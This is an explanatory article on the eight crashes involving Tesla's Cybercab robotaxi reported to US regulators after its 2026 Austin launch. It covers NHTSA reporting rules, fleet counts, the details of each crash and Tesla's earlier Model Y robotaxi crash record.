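# Tesla Cybercab: the eight crashes reported after its 2026 launch in Austin

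## What is the Cybercab, and what began in Austin in September 2026?

The Cybercab is a two-seat electric car that Tesla designed as a driverless taxi. It began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. By 16 November, according to AutoPro's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), US federal safety records listed eight crashes involving the model.

Four of the eight crashes happened in Austin during driverless taxi service, when software was in charge and nobody in the car could have driven it. The other four happened in a test programme, in which a human supervised a Cybercab that had a steering wheel and brake pedal. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, places those four in Austin, Lehi (Utah), Philadelphia and Tampa (Florida).

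### The car and its two versions

Tesla showed a Cybercab prototype in October 2024 and announced the first car off its Texas production line on 17 February 2026. Engineers tested production cars on public roads in the second quarter of the year, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026).

The passenger version has butterfly doors, a bench seat for two, a large touchscreen and a trunk with room for four suitcases. It has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but riders can press a Stop button between the dome lights. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide*, the button ends the ride, signals the car to pull over and connects the rider to Tesla's support staff. The car pulls over once it is safe to do so, so it may not stop immediately as it would with a brake pedal.

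Tesla uses only cameras to detect what is around the car. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, and Amazon's Zoox also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In *‘A Storm of Cybercabs’*, Condon (2026) counts the camera-only design among the things Tesla still has to prove safe around pedestrians.

The test version looks much the same from outside but has manual controls. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* allows for this version by describing the Cybercab as "not typically equipped" with a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla uses these test cars well beyond the cities where it sells Cybercab rides. In Philadelphia, Loynds notes, the company has no licence to run cars autonomously, so a human had to supervise any Cybercab on the road there.

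### Who is driving: Level 2 and Level 4

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The two levels that matter for the Cybercab differ in who has to watch the road.

When a Cybercab with a steering wheel drives in Tampa, the software steers, accelerates and brakes. A test driver, who is a Tesla employee or contractor, sits at the wheel and must stay ready to act at any moment. If the car drifts towards a parked van, the test driver has to notice and correct it. This is Level 2 driver assistance, in which the human is responsible for the driving even when the software does nearly all of the steering and braking.

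When the same model carries a passenger across Austin without a steering wheel, pedals or a test driver, nobody aboard can correct a mistake. The software has to do all of the driving, including bringing the car to a safe stop when something fails. Tesla rates the Cybercab as Level 4 in its guide for emergency crews, meaning that it has to do this only under set conditions, such as in a bounded area or during certain hours of the day. US regulators use the term automated driving system (ADS) for anything at Level 3 or above. A Level 3 system drives by itself but may call on a human to take over.

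The distinction matters when working out what caused a crash. If a test driver was aboard, the software may have made an error that the driver failed to catch, or the driver may have been steering. In driverless service, an error by a person at the wheel is ruled out.

Tesla also has remote operators, who can steer or move a robotaxi over a data link. Loynds reports that remote operators caused some of the more than 40 incidents in Tesla's wider robotaxi crash record, and that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision of some kind. These reports don't measure how often remote operators get a car out of trouble, because a takeover that went well would not have produced a crash report.

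### The Model Y robotaxis that came first

The Cybercab joined a robotaxi service that Tesla had started in Austin in June 2025 with the Model Y, its ordinary production SUV, which has a steering wheel and pedals. The service began with 10 or 12 cars in a limited area and charged a flat fare of $4.20. Tesla watched the cars remotely and, as Fortune (2025) reported on launch day, put a person in the passenger seat in case of trouble.

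That person was a safety monitor. Unlike a test driver, a monitor in the passenger seat had no steering wheel in front of them, though they could still intervene. News reports often call both "safety drivers".

Tesla began removing safety monitors on 22 January 2026, at first from "a few" cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). By September the service had spread to five more cities in Texas and Florida. Condon cites the tracking site RobotaxiTracker, which counted more than 200 Tesla robotaxis running without a safety driver, compared with more than 4,000 for Waymo.

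Riders use one app for both the Cybercab and the Model Y and, at least at launch, could not request a Cybercab. The app sends whichever model is available and large enough, according to Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides* (2026), so a party of three will always get a Model Y.

The Cybercab and the Model Y share an app, a city and the word "robotaxi", so their records are easy to confuse. TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* reports the new car's arrival alongside a crash rate that comes entirely from the older service, since no Cybercab had yet carried a paying rider. The Turkish headline of Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* says that the first two months went badly for Tesla's robotaxis, but those robotaxis had been on the road for some seventeen months and only the Cybercab was new. *Tesla Cybercab to launch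 public rides in Austin Sept 4* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis passed one million miles without supervision just as the Cybercab entered service. That total is therefore almost no evidence of how the new car drives. The Model Y also has a separate, longer crash record.

### The launch

On Thursday 3 September, Tesla sent dozens of gold Cybercabs onto Austin's streets and held an invitation-only event that evening. According to Alvarez, the public could hail one from 5 p.m. the next day.

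The start of service can safely be dated to 3 September, but the date of the first paid ride is less certain. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, says "commercial deployment" began that day. Tesla executives said at the event that rides would use dynamic pricing, with fares that change with demand. But Stanciuc (2026) wrote a day later, in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*, that the company had not said when it would begin to charge.

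NHTSA opened an audit, dated the same day, of Tesla's certification that the car meets federal safety standards.

### How many Cybercabs there are

The published vehicle counts measure different things, and most come from the Texas motor vehicle department's register of driverless vehicles, which listed 45 Cybercabs on the evening before the launch. Xinhua put Tesla's total Texas fleet at that time at 420 vehicles and Engadget put it at 314, but both reported 45 Cybercabs. Engadget added that nobody outside the company could tell how many of the authorized vehicles were working taxis and how many were for testing.

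The register stood at 573 Cybercabs from late October until the afternoon of 17 November, when Tesla added 200 in one batch. The new total of 773 exceeded the 734 Model Ys in Tesla's Texas fleet. These figures come from IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a Chinese report on the Texas records, which warns that a registered car may not have begun carrying passengers. On 26 November Tesla registered another 285 Cybercabs, its largest daily addition, and the total reached 1,107.

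Hale (2026) points out in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that Texas lets Tesla keep this list itself. He compares it with a tally by riders, who had logged 518 different Cybercabs. The riders' tally probably misses some working cars and may include cars that were out one day and parked the next. In October, Tesla gave its last public figure for cars in operation, more than 300 in Austin, according to 金融界's *特斯拉得州Cybercab注册量达1107辆，感恩节单日注册285辆* (2026).

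The figure most likely to mislead is "Population: 1,000 (Estimated)", from NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the opening document of its audit. This is the agency's estimate of how many vehicles the inquiry concerns. It cannot be a count of taxis in service, because the same page describes the Austin deployment as "a small number" of cars and Texas had only 45 registered.

| Date in 2026 | Cybercabs | What the figure counts | Source |
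|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | 45 | On the Texas register | Xinhua |
| 3 September | 1,000 (estimate) | Vehicles the federal audit concerns | NHTSA |
| October | More than 300 | Operating in Austin, by Tesla's account | 金融界 |
| 17 November | 773 | On the Texas register | IT之家 |
| 26 November | 1,107 | On the Texas register | Hale |
| Late November | 518 | Different cars that riders had logged | Hale |

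None of these figures is a production total, but Tesla must have built at least the 1,107 cars it had registered in Texas by late November. The number carrying passengers on a given day was probably much lower.

Of the 1,107 cars, 534 joined the register on or after 17 November, when the data on the eight crashes were already public. Dividing the eight crashes by 1,107 would make Tesla's crash rate look too low, because it would count hundreds of cars that joined after the period the data cover.

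### Area, hours and the move to Dallas

Shortly before the launch, Tesla's existing Model Y robotaxi service in Austin covered about 288 square miles (roughly 750 square kilometres), according to the Tesla news site Teslarati. The Cybercab started in what Stanciuc calls "limited areas of Austin", so that figure is at best an upper bound on the area it served in its first weeks.

Tesla also limited the hours, at first stopping Cybercab rides at 11 p.m. *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin* (Rockweew, 2026) reported that the company had moved the limit to midnight by 17 October. By 19 November, Loynds writes, Tesla was offering robotaxi rides around the clock in all its cities. He links the earlier curfew to the lack of lidar and poorer visibility at night, which is plausible, but he does not attribute this reason to Tesla. The autumn's later rides therefore include more driving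 in the dark than the first ones did, which matters when comparing crashes over time.

Dallas became the second Cybercab city around 19 November. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had told investors in October to expect the launch, and a video from the weekend before it showed more than 50 of the cars in a Dallas parking lot. Passengers in Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami still got the Model Y, according to Kothari in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. In the San Francisco Bay Area, drivers supervised Tesla's cars, as California's rules require. The Dallas service opened after the crash data came out, so the driverless Cybercab crashes among the eight all happened in Austin.

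Tesla has invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for private use. It intends to stop making its Cybertruck pickup in Texas by late summer 2027 to make room for more Cybercabs. Chief executive Elon Musk has spoken of two million Cybercabs in the United States. Kothari advises some scepticism about that number because Tesla has often missed its own targets.

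## How does a crash get into the federal record?

A Cybercab crash enters the federal record when Tesla reports it to NHTSA, as the agency's Standing General Order requires. NHTSA first issued the order in 2021. The version that applies to the Cybercab, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has been in force since 16 June 2025.

The order covered 106 companies in May 2026, including car makers, software developers and robotaxi operators, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Car owners, passengers and government bodies do not have to report. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

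NHTSA reads the reports for signs of safety defects. If one looks serious, the agency can demand more data, inspect the car or open an investigation. It expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year from all the companies combined.

### Which crashes count

NHTSA defines a crash broadly, as any physical impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The Cybercab does not have to touch anything. If it brakes sharply and the van behind it swerves into a parked car, the crash can count because the Cybercab's braking contributed to it.

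The crash must happen on a publicly accessible road. Tesla also reports crashes in parking lots. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* lists a Model Y that touched the corner of a curb at 2 mph while reversing into a parking space.

The automation must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. Even a failed attempt to switch it on counts. A test driver could take the wheel, drive at 30 mph for 30 seconds (a quarter of a mile) and hit a pole, and the crash would still be reportable. The public data don't show who was driving at impact, because companies give the highest level of automation engaged at any time in that window, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), which defines the data fields. The same uncertainty arises when a remote operator takes over a robotaxi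 just before a crash.

Tesla's duty to report begins when it has "notice" of a crash, which can come from the car's own data, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report even if it has not verified the information or disagrees with it, so a first report may be wrong or incomplete. Tesla has to update a five-day report if it receives important new information, but it does not have to look for any, so an injury first listed as "unknown" may stay that way.

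### Five days or a month

Tesla has five calendar days to report a crash if any of these things happened:

- someone died;
- someone went to hospital for treatment;
- an air bag deployed in any of the vehicles;
- any of the vehicles struck a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

These criteria apply to both ADS and Level 2 driver assistance. Before June 2025, companies had one day to report a crash that involved a death, a hospital case or a vulnerable road user. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the agency relaxed the deadline because its own follow-up often began several days later and because companies usually contacted it directly after a notable crash.

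The monthly report covers only less serious crashes in which an ADS was engaged. It is due by the 15th of the month after the company learns of the crash. The company must report any such crash if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000. If it expects damage of $1,000 or less, it must report the crash only if the automated car struck another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved. NHTSA chose these limits to exclude many crashes in which someone else bumps into a stationary robotaxi.

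| Most serious result of the crash | ADS engaged | Level 2 engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital transport, air bag deployment or struck vulnerable road user | Five-day report | Five-day report |
| Tow-away of any vehicle | Five-day report | Five-day report, but only if the car also has an ADS |
| Damage over $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the car hit something or was the only vehicle | Monthly report | No report |
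| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, a tow-away makes a crash reportable if the crash involved a vehicle "equipped with an ADS" (automated driving system), whichever system was engaged at the time. The rule is easy to misread, since the agency's public guide, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, leaves tow-aways out of its summary of the Level 2 criteria. The rule doesn't cover an ordinary Tesla with only Level 2 driver assistance, but it probably covers a Cybercab under test, because the order treats even a prototype ADS as an ADS. If a tow truck takes away either vehicle after a crash involving such a Cybercab, Tesla should report the crash within five days.

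### One scrape, two outcomes

Suppose a Cybercab without a steering wheel backs into a concrete post in an Austin parking lot and does $400 of damage to its paint. Nobody is hurt, and the car drives away. Tesla must report the crash by the 15th of the next month because the automated driving system (ADS) is engaged and no other vehicle is involved.

If a Cybercab with a test driver aboard has the same crash and Tesla classes the engaged system as Level 2, Tesla doesn't have to report it, because no air bag deployed, nobody went to hospital and nobody called a tow truck. The crash may therefore never appear in the federal data.

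The second outcome depends on how Tesla classifies the system. NHTSA's definition of an ADS covers prototypes and applies "regardless of the presence of a safety operator", so the software in a test Cybercab arguably meets it even while a human supervises. Tesla has used the ADS category for supervised cars before. All 17 Model Y crashes in Electrek's list happened with a safety monitor aboard, and Tesla reported them all as ADS crashes. If it classified the test Cybercab the same way, the $400 scrape would be reportable.

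NHTSA sorts crashes into separate files for automated driving systems (ADS) and Level 2 driver assistance, according to which system the company says was engaged. A third file holds crashes for which the company did not specify a system. NHTSA acknowledges that companies have sometimes confused ADS with Level 2 in earlier reports, and it has been working with them on corrections.

The four Cybercab crashes with a test driver probably fall under Level 2, because a human at the wheel was responsible for the driving. If so, Tesla reported them under different rules from the four driverless crashes. The driverless group should include almost every crash in which the Cybercab hit something, however slight the impact. The test-driver group should include only crashes that met one of the more serious criteria, so an unknown number of minor ones may be missing. The test-driver crashes would then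 look worse on average even if the two versions of the car drove equally well.

### Less than two months of service

In the middle of each month, NHTSA publishes new data covering reports it received up to about a month earlier. The release of 16 June 2025, for example, covered reports received through 15 May. The files on its website a year later covered reports received through 15 May 2026. On the same schedule, the release of 16 November 2026 covered reports received through about 15 October.

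Tesla began the Cybercab service on 3 September, so the data cover at most six weeks of driverless service. AutoPro and Loynds both describe the eight crashes as coming after two months. The service had been running for roughly that long when the data came out, but the record doesn't include the last month.

The period is even shorter for minor crashes. The table assumes that Tesla learned of each crash on the day it happened and reported it on the last day allowed.

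| Example of a driverless crash | Report due | Release in which it would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Scrape on 4 September | 15 October | 16 November |
| Scrape on 1 October | 16 November | Mid-December |
| Hospital case on 1 October | 6 October | 16 November |
| Hospital case on 12 October | 17 October | Mid-December |

The report on the second scrape would be due on 16 November because the 15th was a Sunday. Tesla may report early, so the November data could already include a few minor crashes from October. But the company was required to have reported only the minor crashes it learned of in September, which covers four weeks of service. For serious crashes, the data should be complete to about 10 October.

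Spreading the four driverless crashes over two months would understate how often they happened. The test-driver crashes need a different period because the eight could include a test crash from before the launch. Tesla began testing the Cybercab on roads months earlier, and the current files go back to June 2025. The public files give the month and year of each crash, but not the day.

These dates also hold only if Tesla reports on time, which it has not always done. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of the company's crash reporting (AQ25002) after finding many reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it told the agency it had fixed. The audit was meant to establish the cause and extent of the delays and whether any reports were still missing. It began a year before the Cybercab service and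 concerned other Teslas. If Tesla were late again, Cybercab crashes from September could still appear in releases well after November's.

### What Tesla can keep out of public view

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. The narrative matters most to outside readers because only it describes the sequence of events. The other fields, such as the type of object hit and the severity of any injury, are public except for personal details.

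To withhold a narrative from the public, Tesla has to put brackets around the words it considers confidential and send NHTSA's lawyers a separate request with its reasons. NHTSA asks companies to keep such claims narrow, but it has to withhold the bracketed text until its chief counsel rules on the request, and it cannot share it even with state governments. A redaction in the public file therefore means that the company has claimed confidentiality, whether or not NHTSA has accepted the claim.

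Tesla used to withhold every crash narrative in full. According to Electrek, for most of a year it was the only company reporting automated driving system (ADS) crashes that did so, while Waymo, Zoox and others gave detailed accounts. Tesla argued that publishing the narratives would harm it financially because competitors could use the information to judge its progress.

In May 2026, Tesla refiled its older ADS reports without the confidentiality claims, which made public the narratives of all 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026. One crash had appeared in the data as a Model Y hitting a fixed object at 8 mph. According to its narrative, a remote operator had driven the car over a curb and into a metal fence. Other narratives were more favorable to Tesla, describing human drivers running into its stationary cars.

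The release did not cover all of Tesla's crash reports. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) still relied on redacted federal records that November. Autopilot and FSD are the driver-assistance systems in Tesla's ordinary cars, and their crashes belong in the Level 2 file.

Tesla appears to have withheld the narratives of the four Cybercab crashes with a test driver as well. Loynds describes a Cybercab crossing a sidewalk and coming down off the curb, but he doesn't say how the test-driver crash in Lehi happened. He gives only the speed, the vehicle hit and that nobody went to hospital, which the public fields would supply without a narrative. If Tesla did withhold these four narratives, outsiders can't tell from the federal data who or what caused the crashes.

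### The 2026 renewal

Federal agencies need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before they collect information from companies on this scale. In March 2026 NHTSA announced that it would seek approval to keep collecting the crash reports for another three years, and it received 14 comments. Most supported the renewal but asked for changes, several of which would have altered what the public can learn about the Cybercab.

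The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group for car makers and their suppliers, objected to continuing the order in its current form. It asked NHTSA to end Level 2 reporting, arguing that manufacturers must examine every crash they hear of to find the few that qualify. It also asked NHTSA to stop requiring reports of ADS crashes with less than $1,000 of damage and to cut the 30-second window to five seconds, in line with a European rule. Under those changes, the federal record would leave out any Cybercab crash that Tesla classed as Level 2, along with the most minor driverless crashes.

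NHTSA refused, replying that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. It kept the 30-second window to allow for the time a handover between human and software takes, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the software are in control.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, asked for better data after trying to use the reports to compare Level 4 vehicles with human drivers (IIHS, 2026). It had to discard a quarter of the crash records it examined because the incident was off the public road, a human was driving manually, or there had been no crash. It then excluded 78% of the remaining crashes as too minor for a human driver to typically report to the police.

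IIHS asked NHTSA to collect monthly mileage, ban the redaction of whole narratives, and record the level of automation in use just before impact. It also wanted each public record to show whether the crash met the five-day or the monthly criteria. That change would make it much easier to tell the serious Cybercab crashes from the minor ones.

Consumer Reports (2026) supported the renewal and argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. It also criticized the reliance on "notice", because a manufacturer that does not collect crash data from its cars may never learn of a crash. Ford, for instance, learned of a fatal crash involving its BlueCruise driver-assistance system two weeks later from a social media post. This is less of a worry for the driverless Cybercabs, because Tesla runs the fleet and can contact its cars remotely.

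On 26 May NHTSA announced that it would keep the order unchanged. It said that it had designed the order as an early-warning system for defects, not for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies, and that it could demand mileage data in an investigation. It replied on the issue of redactions that federal law limits what it can release, but that it would keep reviewing whether it could publish more of the material companies had marked confidential.

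The latest amendment on NHTSA's list in mid-2026 was the third, issued on 24 April 2025. Its reporting duty lasts three years, until April 2028. NHTSA plans to replace it with a permanent regulation, and the public would be able to comment on a draft.

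## What happened in each of the eight crashes?

In two of the four driverless crashes, another vehicle hit the Cybercab. In the other two, one Cybercab hit a pothole and one drove across a sidewalk and off the curb. None of the Cybercabs was going faster than 5 mph, and nobody reported an injury. The four crashes with a test driver appear to have been more serious. One was a collision at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway, and somebody needed hospital treatment after another, at 5 mph in Austin.

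Most of the public detail comes from a report by the news site Electrek, published on 16 November, the day NHTSA released the data. Loynds drew on that report, and AutoSpies' *Tesla's Cybercab Is Already Racking Up The Crashes* (2026) reposted its opening. AutoPro makes the same argument about speed and may also have relied on Electrek's report. When these accounts agree, they may only be repeating one reading of the federal data.

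The table combines them. "Not given" means the detail is missing from the news accounts, though NHTSA's files may include it. Entries within each group are not in chronological order.

| Month in 2026 | Place | Driving | Cybercab speed | What happened | Injury field | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September or October | Austin | Software, nobody at the controls | 5 mph | Hit a pothole | No injury | Probably public |
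| September or October | Austin, parking lot | Software, nobody at the controls | 5 mph or less | Another car hit the Cybercab | No injury | Probably public |
| September or October | Austin, in traffic | Software, nobody at the controls | 5 mph or less | Another vehicle hit the Cybercab from behind | No injury | Probably public |
| September or October | Austin | Software, nobody at the controls | 3 mph | Crossed a sidewalk and drove off the curb | No injury | Probably public |
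| September | Austin | Level 2 with a test driver | 5 mph | Not given | Minor, with hospital treatment | Withheld |
| September | Lehi, Utah | Level 2 with a test driver | 11 mph | Collision with an SUV | No hospital treatment; a minor injury is possible | Withheld |
| September | Philadelphia, highway | Level 2 with a test driver | 53 mph | Collision with a passenger car | Unknown | Withheld |
| September | Tampa, Florida | Level 2 with a test driver | Not given | Not given | Property damage | Withheld |

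The "Driving" column shows the system that Tesla reported as engaged, which may not have been in control at the moment of impact.

### The four driverless crashes

The pothole, parking-lot, rear-end and sidewalk crashes are probably the four driverless ones, although Loynds, who lists them together, does not say so outright. He notes that the car hit from behind had no driver aboard, and the two speeds he gives fit the 5 mph maximum that AutoSpies reports for driverless service. Details such as crossing a sidewalk would also normally come from a narrative, and Tesla withheld the narratives of the test-driver crashes.

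Some doubt remains because Loynds gives the list just after discussing Tesla's wider robotaxi record, which is mostly Model Y crashes. For example, he mentions a collision with an SUV at 0.40 mph there without saying which model was involved.

**The sidewalk crash** is the one the Cybercab could most clearly have avoided. No other vehicle seems to have been involved, and the car was moving at walking pace. Cars leaving a parking lot normally cross the sidewalk at a driveway, where the curb is lowered, and the Cybercab may have missed it. The damage was probably slight, but a sidewalk is where a car is most likely to meet people on foot. It isn't clear whether the software chose this path or a remote operator did, as one did in the Model Y crash into a metal fence.

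**The pothole crash** was probably avoidable too. At 5 mph a car needs only a few feet to stop, so an attentive driver could usually steer around a visible hole, stopping first if there was no room. But water or shadow can hide a pothole, and the news accounts do not report whether the car detected this one.

Tesla reported a separate pothole crash for September 2026, but it involved a Model Y robotaxi in Dallas and is not one of the eight. According to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, the car drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph with two riders aboard, one of whom later claimed to have sought medical care.

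**The rear-end crash** was probably the fault of the driver behind, who is normally responsible for keeping a safe distance. The Cybercab could have contributed by braking sharply for no good reason. An investigator would need to know whether it was already stopped and, if not, how hard it braked.

**The parking-lot crash** also seems to have been mainly the other driver's fault, since Loynds describes the Cybercab as "being hit by another car". The Cybercab could have done little to avoid the crash if it had stopped in a marked space, but it would share the blame if it had stopped across a lane or was creeping out in front of the other car.

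The low speeds are weak evidence of how hard these two impacts were, because the federal speed field covers only the reporting company's vehicle. If a van hit a stationary Cybercab at 25 mph, the recorded speed would still be zero. Each crash probably caused damage above the $1,000 reporting threshold, unless Tesla reported crashes it didn't have to.

AutoPro describes all four as light scrapes in parking lots or at narrow intersections. That description fits the parking-lot crash but only loosely fits the others, especially the one in which the car drove off a curb.

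### The four crashes with a test driver

AutoPro dates all four of these crashes to September 2026, so none came from the months of earlier testing. AutoSpies says Tesla's driver assistance was engaged in each. If Tesla reported them under the Level 2 rules, each must have involved a person taken to hospital, an air bag deployment, a towed vehicle or a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist.

**The Philadelphia highway crash** had the highest known speed of the eight. AutoSpies and AutoPro both write that the Cybercab hit another car at 53 mph (85 km/h). Loynds says only that it was a crash "with a passenger car", which is safer wording. The public data give the other vehicle's type, but that alone does not show which vehicle hit the other.

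One of Tesla's Model Y reports from July 2025, which Electrek reproduced, lists a crash with an SUV, and its movement fields appear to show that the Tesla was stopped and the SUV was driving straight ahead. Similar fields for the Philadelphia crash might show whether the other car was stopped, turning or changing lanes. But without the narrative, they would not show whether the software made a mistake or whether the test driver had time to correct it.

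The 53 mph is also the Cybercab's speed before the crash, not the difference in speed between the two cars. At that speed, brushing a car going 50 mph in the same direction is a much milder collision than running into a stationary car.

**The Lehi crash** involved an SUV and happened at 11 mph. According to Loynds, nobody went to hospital. If Tesla filed it as a Level 2 crash, that was most likely because an air bag deployed or a vehicle was towed. The same reasoning applies to **the Tampa crash**, for which Loynds mentions only property damage.

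**The Austin test crash** happened at 5 mph and caused an injury that Tesla classed as minor with hospital treatment. The news accounts do not identify what the Cybercab collided with or who was hurt. The injured person could have been the test driver, someone in another vehicle or a pedestrian.

Accounts also differ on where these crashes happened. AutoPro places all four in states that had not licensed robotaxis. That can't be right if Loynds's list of cities is correct, because Tesla was already running robotaxis in Texas and Florida. The description does fit Pennsylvania, where Tesla had no permit, and AutoPro may have extended it from Philadelphia to all four crashes. Loynds's list is more specific and probably more reliable.

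His article mentions property damage in Florida and then the 53 mph crash in the same sentence, so they are easy to mistake for one crash. AutoSpies and AutoPro both place the 53 mph crash in Philadelphia, so the Florida crash must be a separate one.

### Which crashes caused injuries?

At least one crash caused a reported injury, and there were probably two. Both were probably among the crashes with a test driver.

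Webtekno reports two crashes with injuries, both in high-speed tests with a test driver. Loynds, however, describes an injury in Austin at 5 mph and gives the injury field for the 53 mph crash as "unknown". Webtekno is probably right about the test drivers and wrong about the speeds, so the two accounts conflict less than they first seem to.

The main risk is to mistake the Austin injury for one in driverless service. Austin is where the Cybercab carries passengers, and 5 mph is also the speed of the pothole crash. If the two were the same event, a paying passenger might have been the one who went to hospital. Three things suggest that they were separate:

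- Loynds describes most of the four minor events as harmless and then turns to "other crashes" that led to hospital treatment.
- He names Austin as one of the four cities where a Cybercab crashed with a test driver aboard.
- AutoPro says that none of the four driverless crashes caused an injury.

The second injury crash may be the one in Lehi. The injury field in NHTSA's data uses set phrases, and Electrek's copy of Tesla's earlier reports includes "Minor W/O Hospitalization" and "Property Damage. No Injured Reported". Loynds writes of "property damage" in Florida but says of Lehi that "no one was hospitalized". If he was paraphrasing the field, somebody in Lehi had a minor injury that did not need hospital treatment. The two injury crashes would then have happened at 5 mph and 11 mph, neither during a high-speed test.

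Webtekno may instead have counted the Philadelphia crash as the second, which would explain the reference to high speed. But "unknown" means only that Tesla had not established whether anyone was hurt.

The entries for Lehi and Philadelphia in NHTSA's Level 2 file should show which reading is right. Based on the accounts published so far, one test-driver crash led to hospital treatment, and the outcome of the fastest crash is unknown.

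Even "hospitalization" covers a wide range of cases. The Machine Record lists the Dallas pothole crash under the federal category "minor w/ hospitalization", although in the narrative a customer only "alleged they sought medical care". The injury in Austin may have needed only a precautionary check-up, or it could have been something like a broken wrist.

### The Cybercab without a door panel

In early October a Reddit user posted photographs of a gold Cybercab stopped on South Broad Street in Philadelphia, a little over a mile south of City Hall. The outer panel of its driver-side door was missing. The user had not seen the crash but thought it looked low-speed.

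Lambert (2026) found in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* that the pictures supported this. The window glass was intact and the structure under the panel did not look bent. The other damage was minor, with crumpled trim below the door and scuffs towards the rear. A dark sedan had stopped behind the Cybercab, but it may not have been involved.

The damage probably looked worse than it was. Tesla makes the Cybercab's body panels from molded plastic and attaches them with fasteners a mechanic can reach from the inside. A passing vehicle that caught the edge of the door might pull off the whole panel without bending the frame.

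The door-panel crash probably isn't one of the eight. Lambert wrote on 7 October that it had happened that week, and in the photographs it looks like a low-speed impact on a city street. The only Philadelphia crash that the news accounts describe from the federal data happened in September, on a highway, at 53 mph.

Loynds mentions two Cybercab incidents in the Philadelphia area, which is confusing. If both were in the federal data, it would show five test-driver crashes, counting those in Austin, Lehi and Tampa. The simplest explanation is that he counted both the door-panel crash and the one on the highway.

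Its absence from the eight does not mean that Tesla failed to report it. Lambert notes that nobody outside the company knows whether the software was driving or who was at fault. Whether Tesla had to report the crash depends on details that the photographs do not show:

| If this is what happened | Would it be in the November data? |
|---|---|
| The test driver was driving, with no automation engaged in the 30 seconds before impact | No, because Tesla had nothing to report |
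| Level 2 was engaged, and the only result was a damaged car that could drive away | No, because the crash was too minor |
| Level 2 was engaged, and a truck towed the car away | Yes, if Tesla reported it within five days |
| Tesla classed the software as an automated driving system, and the crash was minor | Probably not, because the report was not due until 16 November |

In the last case, the crash should appear in the release due in mid-December.

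### Tesla's response and later corrections

The reports Tesla filed with NHTSA are its only known account of the eight crashes. According to AutoPro, Tesla withheld the narratives of the four test-driver crashes, saying they contained confidential business information. AutoPro also carries a Tesla statement from the day the data was released, but it is about a €3 billion investment to build Cybercabs near Berlin, which a senior manager in Germany confirmed.

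No corrections to the eight reports are known, but the public files have not had a scheduled update since 16 November. Any changes Tesla has made to the entries since then may not appear until the mid-December release.

The entry likeliest to need a change is the one for the Philadelphia highway crash, because its injury field still reads "unknown".

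## What did Tesla's earlier robotaxi crashes look like?

Most crashes in Tesla's Model Y robotaxi service happened at very low speed. Tesla has released accounts of the first 17, and in eight of those another road user ran into the Tesla. In most of the other nine, the Tesla hit something while its software was driving, but in two a remote operator was driving. Remote operators were also driving in three more crashes in 2026.

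### From 14 crashes to 43

Tesla had reported 14 crashes after about eight months of service in Austin, according to the insurance news site Claims Journal. Five happened in December 2025 and January 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. The total reached 17 with the March 2026 crashes and 22 by July. Lambert (2026) put it at 36 by mid-October in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*.

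The November data brought the total to more than 40 crashes. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 43, including 19 with a safety monitor aboard and 24 with nobody supervising from inside the car. The newsletter is sharply critical of Tesla, but its count is consistent with the earlier totals and with Loynds's figure of "over 40".

Neither makes clear whether the figure includes Cybercab crashes. It probably doesn't include all eight, because that would leave 35 for the Model Y, fewer than Lambert had already counted. It may include the four that were driverless, which belong in the same federal file as the Model Y crashes. The Model Y total is therefore probably between 39 and 43.

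Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Some increase was likely, because Tesla was adding cars. In June, a tracking site showed about 16 active robotaxis in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston. It later showed more than 200 running without a safety driver.

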